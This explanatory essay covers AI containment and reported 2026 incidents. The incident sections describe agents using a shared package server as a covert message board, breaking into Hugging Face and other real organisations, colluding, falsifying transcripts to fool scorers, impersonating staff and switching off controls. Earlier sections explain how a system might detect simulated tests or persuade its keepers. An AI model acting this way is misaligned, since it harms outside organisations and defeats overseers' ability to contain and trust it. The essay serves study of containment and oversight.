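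Limiting the number of bits in the oracle's answers limits how much it can express, but not how much happens as a result. A government that asks whether a new vaccine is safe may give it to millions of people because of a one-bit answer. An oracle that answered such questions for years could steer policy without sending a hidden message, by choosing when to give wrong answers. Armstrong would reset the oracle after every run to make it harder to carry out a plan over many answers. He expects restricting its input to help less, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the questions, and its keepers would not know how much they had revealed.

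The larger obstacle is the burden containment puts on a project. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy call a containment method "light" if it takes about as much work as adopting a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows the work, and "heavy" if it severely reduces the system's usefulness. Restricting the system to a short list of permitted answers is heavy. They note that most earlier proposals were heavy too, and that competitive projects would probably not adopt them.

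### An agent with no reason to reach outside

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter tried to design an agent that would have nothing to gain from the outside world. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who sets it tasks and rewards it for its answers. Opening the door ends the session. The agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward in the current session and gives no weight to anything later.

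For example, the agent could spend the whole session on its task and earn 8 points. Or it could spend part of the session persuading the operator to do it a favour outside, which would earn 6 points now and 1,000 in later sessions. An agent that counted all future reward would compare 1,006 with the total from honest work, and might well choose the favour. Cohen's agent counts only the current session's reward, so it compares 6 with 8 and does its task. Nothing can go out and come back before the door opens, so power over the outside world can't earn the agent any reward that it counts.

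The agent still has to learn what determines its reward, and it could get this wrong. If the operator always rewards repairs that later turn out well, the record fits the theory that reward depends on what the operator types in the room as well as it fits the theory that reward depends on how the repair works out months later. An agent that believed the second theory would have a reason to influence events outside the room. Cohen and his colleagues therefore penalise theories that take more memory to compute, assuming that modelling the room alone takes less memory than modelling the outside world as well. Given their assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually loses any incentive to seek outside power, and that it does at least as well as a human mentor it learns from.

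"Eventually" is a serious limitation, because the proof doesn't cover what the agent does while it is still learning. The method also needs far too much computation to be built as described. And the result depends on the room actually being sealed, because if influence could get out and back in during a session, the agent could again benefit from having power outside.

An agent with no reason to influence the world can still influence it, because the operator eventually leaves with its answers. The agent is indifferent to what happens after that. It would give the bank's engineer repairs that look right when the session ends, but it would get no extra reward if they kept working afterwards. It might also try to flatter or bully the engineer into typing a higher reward.

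It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Cohen's agent is defined to maximise only the reward from a single session. Training a language model on short tasks does not guarantee that it will pursue only short-term goals.

### Simulated worlds

The keepers could test the system by placing it in a convincing copy of the outside world and letting it think it has escaped. If it misbehaves there, they shut it down before it has affected anything real. Armstrong suggests using several nested virtual machines, so that a system that breaks out of one is still inside another.

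The layers might deter even a system that has seen through the first, because it could never be sure that it had reached the real world. Suppose it would gain G from acting freely in the real world and lose L if its keepers caught it misbehaving in a simulation. If it thinks the probability that it is still in a simulation is p, misbehaving is a bad bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G, or:

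p > G / (G + L)

If a system values freedom as much as what it would lose by being caught, any suspicion above 50 percent that it is being tested will deter it from trying to escape. If freedom is worth ten times what it would lose, it has to be at least 91 percent sure of a test to be deterred. A system that expects its keepers to replace it soon anyway has little to lose, so its threshold could be close to 100 percent.

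The rehearsal works only if the system can't tell it from the real thing. Armstrong thinks false layers of reality would suit an oracle that handles highly technical questions, which reveal less about people. Language models are at the opposite extreme because their training data describes the real world in enormous detail, along with computers, experiments and probably the idea of testing an AI in a simulation. Such a system could notice that a simulated office receives too few emails. If it recognizes the rehearsal, its good behavior shows only that it knows how to behave well, which isn't evidence that it would do so outside the simulation.

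### Walls and proofs

Physical isolation does not require deceiving the system, and engineers understand locks and shielded rooms well. But it depends on the staff, and Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may add a connection to get around a technical problem.

Software walls are more convenient but usually have flaws. A proof that the code meets its specification can rule out many of them. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed such a proof for seL4, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The work took about 20 person-years. Later proofs showed that seL4 can keep programs in separate compartments.

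DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, then sponsored a test on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. A team of professional attackers started with access to one compartment of the helicopter's software, and they couldn't break out of it to disrupt the flight. This is about the best evidence there is for software confinement, because the attackers were skilled humans trying to escape.

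Linux, by comparison, has more than 30 million lines of code, and nobody expects to verify all of an ordinary system. Instead, a small verified core can run the unverified software inside a compartment. The harder problem is that every proof has assumptions. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, and they don't rule out leaks through the timing of events. AI models also run on graphics processors, which Babcock and colleagues single out as a weak point. Graphics processors have complex built-in software and share memory with the host computer, but lack the protections that ordinary processors have.

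A security proof can be valid even if one of its assumptions is flawed, but the box may then be less secure than the proof implies. Human attackers have exploited hardware in ways its designers had not imagined, and a cleverer system might find more.

### Why use a box that might fail?

Babcock and his co-authors want a box for laboratory tests, even an imperfect one. To show why, they describe an AI trained to get the highest possible score in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Human players have already found faults that let them skip to the end of the game. To the AI, such faults would be no different from running and jumping, and it would use any that raised its score. If it found a fault in the software underneath the game, it might use that too, perhaps without even knowing that people exist.

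Researchers would discover such behavior through testing, but the test itself could be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues therefore want the box to produce trustworthy evidence as well as keep the system in. The system should not be able to alter its own records. Researchers should be able to repeat a test and get exactly the same result, so they can investigate anything odd. They should also be able to restore the machine to a clean state after each test, and tests running at the same time should not be able to exchange messages.

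They consider every existing method inadequate alone and propose overlapping layers with alarms. A system with a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each of three independent layers would get through all three once in 1,000 attempts, on average. Real layers are rarely independent, since they may share hardware or a mistaken assumption. But even a layer that fails can help if it takes time to break and the attempt sets off an alarm. The test environments that agents got out of in 2026 were less secure than this, so those failures don't fairly test the proposal.

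How strictly a system should be confined depends on how intelligent it is. Babcock and his co-authors think that above some level of intelligence, people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and that above a still higher level, they should handle even its log files with great care. It is hard to know which level a new system has reached, since one intended for narrow tasks might turn out to be more capable than anyone expected.

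### Which methods require the guards to be cleverer?

Bait and simulated worlds work by fooling the system, so they depend most on the keepers being cleverer than it is. The safety of talking to the system also depends heavily on relative ability, and the persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems far short of superintelligence are already better than skilled people at changing opinions by text. Barring anyone who talks to the system from releasing it removes part of this danger, because the system then also has to influence people it cannot talk to.

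Physical walls and limits on the number of answers work like the shell of Ashby's tortoise, blocking a message however clever its sender is. But a superintelligence might notice a channel that the designers overlooked, so a wall that can contain today's systems may not contain their successors. The safety of the short-horizon agent depends mostly on whether it really has the goal its designers gave it. If it does, greater intelligence gives it no reason to reach outside the box, but if training has left it with some longer-term aim, greater intelligence makes it more dangerous.

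In some subjects, guards can check answers that they could never have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm with a pencil that 83 × 97 is correct. Similarly, a fairly small program can check a formal proof that no human could have written. An oracle limited to such questions could be far cleverer than its guards and still be unable to make them accept a wrong answer. The bank could use this method if it stated exactly what its payment program must and must never do, and accepted only repairs that came with a proof that they meet those requirements. Few banks could write such a statement for all of their software. Where they couldn't, they would depend on engineers reading the repairs, and this protection weakens as the model becomes better at writing code than the engineers are at reading it.

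## Have real AI systems stayed in their boxes?

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real computers that were not part of their assigned work. The known cases happened in tests and training, where agents often have fewer safeguards than the versions companies sell. For example, cybersecurity tests measure how well a model can break into systems, so testers often switch off the filters that would stop it from trying.

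In some cases, the agents defeated a barrier. In others, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake, or testers had granted internet access on purpose and relied on the agents not to misuse it. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating these cases as the same, because an agent that misuses access it already has is a different problem from one that escapes its sandbox.

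| Case (2026) | Limit on the agents | What became of the limit | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | No internet, apart from a server that fetched software | Defeated | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Servers entered; credentials, some data and code taken |
| Apparent OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Could read the web but not write to it | Defeated | OpenAI staff | About 18,000 stray posts |
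| OpenAI training run, September 20 | Filter on web addresses | Defeated | OpenAI | A question sent to an outside chatbot |
| Claude at three organisations, from April | Supposedly no internet | Left open | Anthropic, in July | Credentials and data taken; harmful code ran on 15 systems |
| Gemini at three organisations, May | Supposedly no internet | Left open | Irregular, the testing company | Three protected systems entered |
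| UK AI Security Institute tests, July | Instructions | Access granted | The institute | None known |
| Gemini agents at Epoch AI, October | The model's own safeguards, then a series of blocks | Access granted, then blocks defeated | Epoch AI | Attempted break-ins; impersonation of staff |

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that broke into it were working on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string, the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. The sandboxes had one deliberate opening, an internal server from which agents could install software packages, much like the component server on the bank's short list of permitted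 addresses. The internal server had its own internet connection to fetch the packages.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later reconstructed what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to work in isolation from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to use the package server as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. About 95 percent of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

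The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours of setting up the board they had found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. But a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they were looking for records that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents that already had their flags gained nothing from the break-in.

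Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a group of its computers. OpenAI says the attacks did not affect its products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alarm at OpenAI detected the agents' activity on its own network. While investigating, staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental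 attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

According to its technical report, OpenAI had been getting warnings for nearly eight weeks. In late May, an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On June 27, an alarm went off and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

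### Other barriers that OpenAI's agents got around

Outside researchers found another message board on a little-used German wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were looking things up on the web under time pressure. They could apparently read the internet but were not supposed to write to it, and they found a way to use their read access to write. Yudkowsky had pointed out this weakness in "input-only" connections long before. The agents used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI employees found out, and most of the activity stopped a day later. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they could see the posts but not the agents' reasoning.

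On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a filter on web addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

### The connection that nobody had closed

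The security company Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for several AI developers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had broken into three real organisations during tests in Irregular's environments. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden flag. The prompt described the test as a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

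In four runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, which Claude attacked. Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. In the last case, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application.

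The earliest of these incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 23 and 24. By the time of its report, it had managed to reach two organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Three models were responsible, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

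Armstrong's idea of a simulated world depends on a system believing that the simulation is real. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake of taking something real for a simulation, and Anthropic's prompt encouraged it. A model that spends much of its training and testing in simulated workplaces has some reason to think that the next one is simulated too, so testers need to be certain that nothing in a test is real before they tell the model so.

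Google's Gemini had done something similar in May. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reports that it guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in two others. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model mistook the three websites for part of the test and stopped in each case. Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Semafor reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The developers blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular, while Meta and Irregular both denied that a sandbox escape had occurred. Their denial was literally correct, because there was no barrier for the agents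 to escape.

### When the testers had granted access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave AI agents internet access while they tried to solve cybersecurity challenges, with the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence volunteers who maintain open-source software.

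AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had lasted from July 25 to 28, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The attempts began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the testers had recent warning of what such agents might do.

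An experiment in October started with open access and added barriers over time. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested how agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with the model's usual safeguards on, would handle an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that nobody told the agents to break in anywhere, but also that nobody had asked Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, for its consent.

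On October 20, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's website for administrators' credentials and private test logs. (Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives the number as 80.) Epoch noticed and set up a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some of them posing as Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set for them. Trajectory Labs discovered this when it read the agents' transcripts, and warned Epoch the next morning.

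The two organisations then moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, and TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes what followed. On October 23, some agents realised they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site. Trajectory Labs blocked their route, and an agent found another. After the company set up a stricter block, an agent still retrieved the site's public pages through an outside service. The agents also built a message board out of a shared store of software packages, as OpenAI's agents had done. The last runs had no network, only a mock control that appeared to be blocking one. Agents switched the control off in all three completed runs.

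Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch has not independently confirmed which model the agents used. The experiment combined an impossible goal with constant pressure to continue, so it is good evidence of what such pressure can produce but poor evidence of how agents usually behave. An ordinary customer could write the same instructions without meaning harm.

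### How much could outsiders check?

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the organisations where they happened. The Hugging Face attack had the most thorough outside investigation, and even that was narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and answered seven questions, mostly about the week from July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report, but they say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how its training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

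A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to trace misbehavior to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

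The records were also not fully reliable. Babcock and colleagues had asked for a box whose occupant cannot alter the evidence, but in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had falsified entries, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

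Three people also could not read about 1,300 transcripts in the time available, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Oversight of a large group of agents may often have to work like this, because nobody can read so much unaided. The quality of the oversight then depends on a model that also needs to be overseen.

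### Were these ordinary security failures?

Many of the mistakes are familiar, which suggests that better engineering would prevent a repeat. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes roughly this view. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one set of credentials for the package server. The company monitored agents' reasoning in much of its other work but not in these tests, and it let a run continue after an alarm had led responders to it.

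OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. Both results come from OpenAI itself, and it improved its monitoring using what it had learned from this incident, so the first result doesn't show that the monitors would catch unfamiliar behavior.

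The cases at Irregular fit this reading well. Claude got in through weak passwords and similar basic faults, and checking the connection beforehand would have kept it off the internet. Anthropic describes its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Semafor reports that Irregular has since removed all internet access from the models it tests, although the company told CyberScoop that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access.

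An open connection explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why some continued after identifying those systems as real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying its target as a real company. At OpenAI, agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, then joined it. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the attackers' conduct "genie behavior". It resembles that of the evolved programs that met the letter of a goal. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but data theft can harm a company even when the agent isn't trying to cause damage.

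OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. It found that one of the training runs behind the research model had increasingly rewarded complicated forms of cheating, and that its agents rarely gave up. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This suggests a fairly ordinary remedy, which is to remove impossible tasks or reward agents for reporting them. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards such reports.

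### Do capable agents find whatever gap exists?

Others see the same events as early evidence that patching will not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security controls, because agents are becoming more capable. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

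The events of the first week of July are the best support for this view. After finding a breach, OpenAI repaired the server and restricted what agents could do with it. The agents escaped again within about a day of restarting, through a flaw nobody had known about. Much the same happened to Trajectory Labs with its successive blocks. The September agent got past a filter less than four weeks after OpenAI had published its plans for tighter network controls, though this time OpenAI stopped the run before anyone reported a break-in.

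A gap is much easier to find when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would discover a particular flaw. If a company runs 30,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one discovers it is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95 percent. If the agents share a message board, all of them can then get out, instead of only the one that found the flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which let the group do things that probably no single agent could have done.

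But some of the agents' attempts failed. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly on July 9, OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it got out through the package server instead. Agents also took over a customer's program at Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal says its own isolation held. Investigators found no sign that any agent had erased earlier entries from its transcript, although many aimed to. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 approached software maintainers without success.

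The agents in the Hugging Face case mostly got out through a service the designers had provided for them. Ray's digital organisms had flooded his network in the same way in 1997. These cases are a reason to remove services from a sandbox, or at least to treat each one as part of its boundary. They are much weaker evidence that a sandbox with no services would fail.

The two readings overlap on most of what happened but lead to different predictions. If carelessness was the cause, escapes should become rare where companies isolate their sandboxes, watch the agents and respond to alarms. If capable agents usually find a gap, escapes should continue even there. The events of September and October somewhat favour the second reading, but a filter on web addresses is a weak barrier, and Trajectory Labs was improvising. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a persistent agent with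 an impossible task and partial internet access is likely to look for fuller access, and that testers should expect some agents to find it.

### How many agents stayed inside?

News reports describe the agents that got out, and companies seldom count the ones that didn't. Without that number, nobody can say how often confinement fails. Three of these cases do give some indication, but the answers are very far apart:

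- Anthropic found six runs with a break-in among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500.
- AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12.
- At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands used the message board. But of the 533 that were active on it during the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

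These three figures count different acts by different models, and each depends heavily on the circumstances. In five of Anthropic's six runs, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target, so the rate depends partly on how many tests were broken. The OpenAI agents on the board had already looked for a way around their task, and hundreds of others were urging them on. A bank could not use any of these figures directly to estimate the risk from its overnight repair agent. It would need to know how often similar agents go wrong on similar work, and nobody has published that.

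The count of failures is incomplete too. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and Google learned about May's break-ins in late July. Other companies may not have searched their records as thoroughly, and victims can't report break-ins they didn't notice. So a low rate in the published record could mean either that agents rarely get out or that most escapes go undetected.

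### What the boxes of 2026 were not

None of these agents was superintelligent. They accidentally sabotaged each other's work and misread the scoring rules, and Claude took a correct date as proof that its world was fake. A much more capable system would presumably escape the same boxes at least as easily.

None of the boxes that agents got out of was strict, either. Each had a package server, a live connection or permission to browse. Trajectory Labs' final set of runs came closest to testing a sealed machine, because the agents switched off the mock control and still had no network to use. Three runs with one kind of model are very little evidence, and any system that needed a network connection to get out would have had the same result. But the runs do separate trying to get out from being able to, since the box held agents that would have failed any test of good behavior.

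Whether a model's weights got out is a separate question from what its agents did. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three incidents, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack does not describe a theft of weights. OpenAI could therefore stop every agent running on the research model, which it did by July 25, and lock the weight files away. Nobody could do that with Conficker, because its copies were on millions of other people's machines.

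## Will anyone keep a useful AI in a box?

OpenAI's sandboxes had a package server because agents that write software need packages. Owners open most boxes deliberately, for sensible reasons like this one. Some writers conclude that confinement will fail for economic reasons even if engineers can make it secure, because a system that acts is worth more than one that only answers questions. The incidents of 2026 tested this argument by giving AI companies strong reasons to close their boxes again at their own expense.

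### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work as a tool rather than an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve something, but a tool displays the answer instead of carrying it out. Google Maps, for example, ranks the possible routes, and the user drives. Karnofsky thought a very capable tool AI could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

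In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against the idea that people will keep a useful AI in a box. He argues that agents are more useful than tools because people want tasks done, not just instructions for doing them. He also argues that agents learn better, so tools would fall behind even at giving answers.

The first claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share h of the original time, and a machine does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

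1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a repair at the bank takes eight hours of programming, followed by two hours of checking by the engineer. A model that does the programming in six minutes makes the whole job about 4.8 times faster. Even a faster model can't make it more than five times faster, because the two hours of checking remain. Without the check, the six-minute model would make the job 100 times faster. As models get faster, the check takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the bank gains more by removing it.

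In some work, people eventually stop contributing anything useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first the humans chose most of the moves. The programs improved, and by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the other team's human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square.

His example from finance is less one-sided. If a human causes half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, faster computers can at most double the firm's speed, so fast traders leave people out. In 2012 faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in under an hour. Gwern thinks this was to be expected, since a firm with many people in the process would be too slow to make a profit. But Knight needed a rescue within days, and a rival acquired it the following year. Trading remained automatic, within limits such as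 circuit breakers, which halt a market when prices move too far. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

Businesses don't always gain from agents. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel 40 percent of agent projects within two years, largely because they chose work where agents can't achieve much. If that is right, many companies are letting AI out of the box before they know whether doing so is profitable. This counts against the claim that agents are always worth more, but it doesn't suggest that companies will keep AI in a box.

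### Do agents learn better?

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a component fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a learner has to find that temperature to within one degree. If the learner chooses the tests, it can start at 500, then try 250 or 750, and finish after ten tests, because each one halves the range. If somebody else picks the temperatures at random, the learner will probably need a thousand tests or more. This is a simple case of what Gwern calls active learning.

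Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent can do whatever the best tool can. This is a fair point about ability, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, but it leaves out the damage an agent might do while learning this.

Most of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside a computer. A network can choose which parts of an input to process, how long to keep calculating, or which examples to train on next, all without an internet connection. AlphaGo also improved on human play without one, by playing against itself. Gwern's second claim is a good reason to let a system make choices, but only a weak reason to let it act on other people's computers.

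Language models fit both sides of the argument. They acquire most of their general knowledge from fixed text, without choosing anything, and then improve through reinforcement learning, often by acting through tools. The agent that got past OpenAI's web filter in September did so during a training run. If reinforcement learning is what makes models good at long tasks, their makers will want to keep using it, and they will need boxes for agents as well as oracles.

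### Many services instead of one agent

A business might not need a general agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He proposes looking at how people produce AI systems and what they use them for, an alternative he calls "comprehensive AI services". *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on LessWrong, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler treats agents as one product among many. He doesn't consider them "a natural or necessary engine of progress", according to a passage quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, a similar page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

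The bank could divide its overnight agent into four services that together would do nearly everything the agent did. One would read the payment program and report the fault, another would write a repair, a third would test it on a sealed machine, and the last would install it if it passed. No service could both write code and install it.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later forum post, objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which companies train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. As the post recalls it, Drexler pictured developers training a separate model from scratch for each task. Today the bank would probably use the same general model for all four services. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler restated his idea to account for language models and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of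 services.

The objection is a bigger problem for Drexler's forecast than for confinement. A box limits what a running system may do, so the bank can give four copies of one model four different sets of permissions. But the copies share the same blind spots, so the testing service may miss the mistake that the writing service makes.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a more serious weakness. Each of OpenAI's agents had one limited task and its own sandbox, which is close to Drexler's description, but about 1,200 of them worked together through a shared service. Dividing the work protects the bank only as long as the agents stay separate. Some jobs are also hard to divide. An instruction to make as much money as possible from an account sets no limit on the result, and plenty of people would pay for an agent that could carry it out.

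### Do failures teach restraint?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Gwern that having a person approve every action won't last. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the owner loses out to a less safe competitor. But they regard such approval as an extreme form of control with many alternatives. An owner can give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

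They also expect owners to want these controls: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main example is the self-driving car. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Its owner then decided to close it. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

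Four companies are a small sample, and the case of the fourth, Tesla, is still open. Cars are also a favourable case, because crashes happen in public and everyone knows whose car it was. If a bank's agent installs a faulty repair, thieves may not exploit it until months later, and the customers who lose money may never learn why. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers all neglected safety while other people bore the consequences, and stopped when regulation made them bear the consequences themselves. So their optimism is about regulated markets and depends on somebody being able to trace the failure.

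Another reason for restraint is that agents are unreliable. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that repairs 95 percent of faults correctly is hard to leave alone at night if nobody can predict which 5 percent it will get wrong. This reason for restraint would weaken as agents became more reliable, whether or not they had become safe.

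*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful organisations, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend months vetting a tool that detects sepsis, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today, and the paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In 2025, xAI took its chatbot Grok down only briefly after an update led it to call itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it questions.

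Both examples concern systems that answer questions. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking the hospital, but usually can't connect one to the system that orders drugs. The reply is more convincing about AI companies, which the group considers among the most important users of AI. These companies are lightly regulated and very skilled, and little prevents them from giving a new model wide access to their own computers. Most of the failures of 2026 happened in their tests and training runs.

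### What is a permission worth?

The bank's decision is easier to follow with numbers. All of the figures here are invented. Suppose a serious failure would cost the bank $10 million, and it considers giving its model one permission after another:

| Permission added | Benefit per year | Added chance of a serious failure per year | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer engineers' questions | $200,000 | 0.1% | $10,000 |
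| Run tests on a sealed machine | $300,000 | 0.2% | $20,000 |
| Download approved components | $150,000 | 0.5% | $50,000 |
| Install repairs without approval | $250,000 | 2% | $200,000 |
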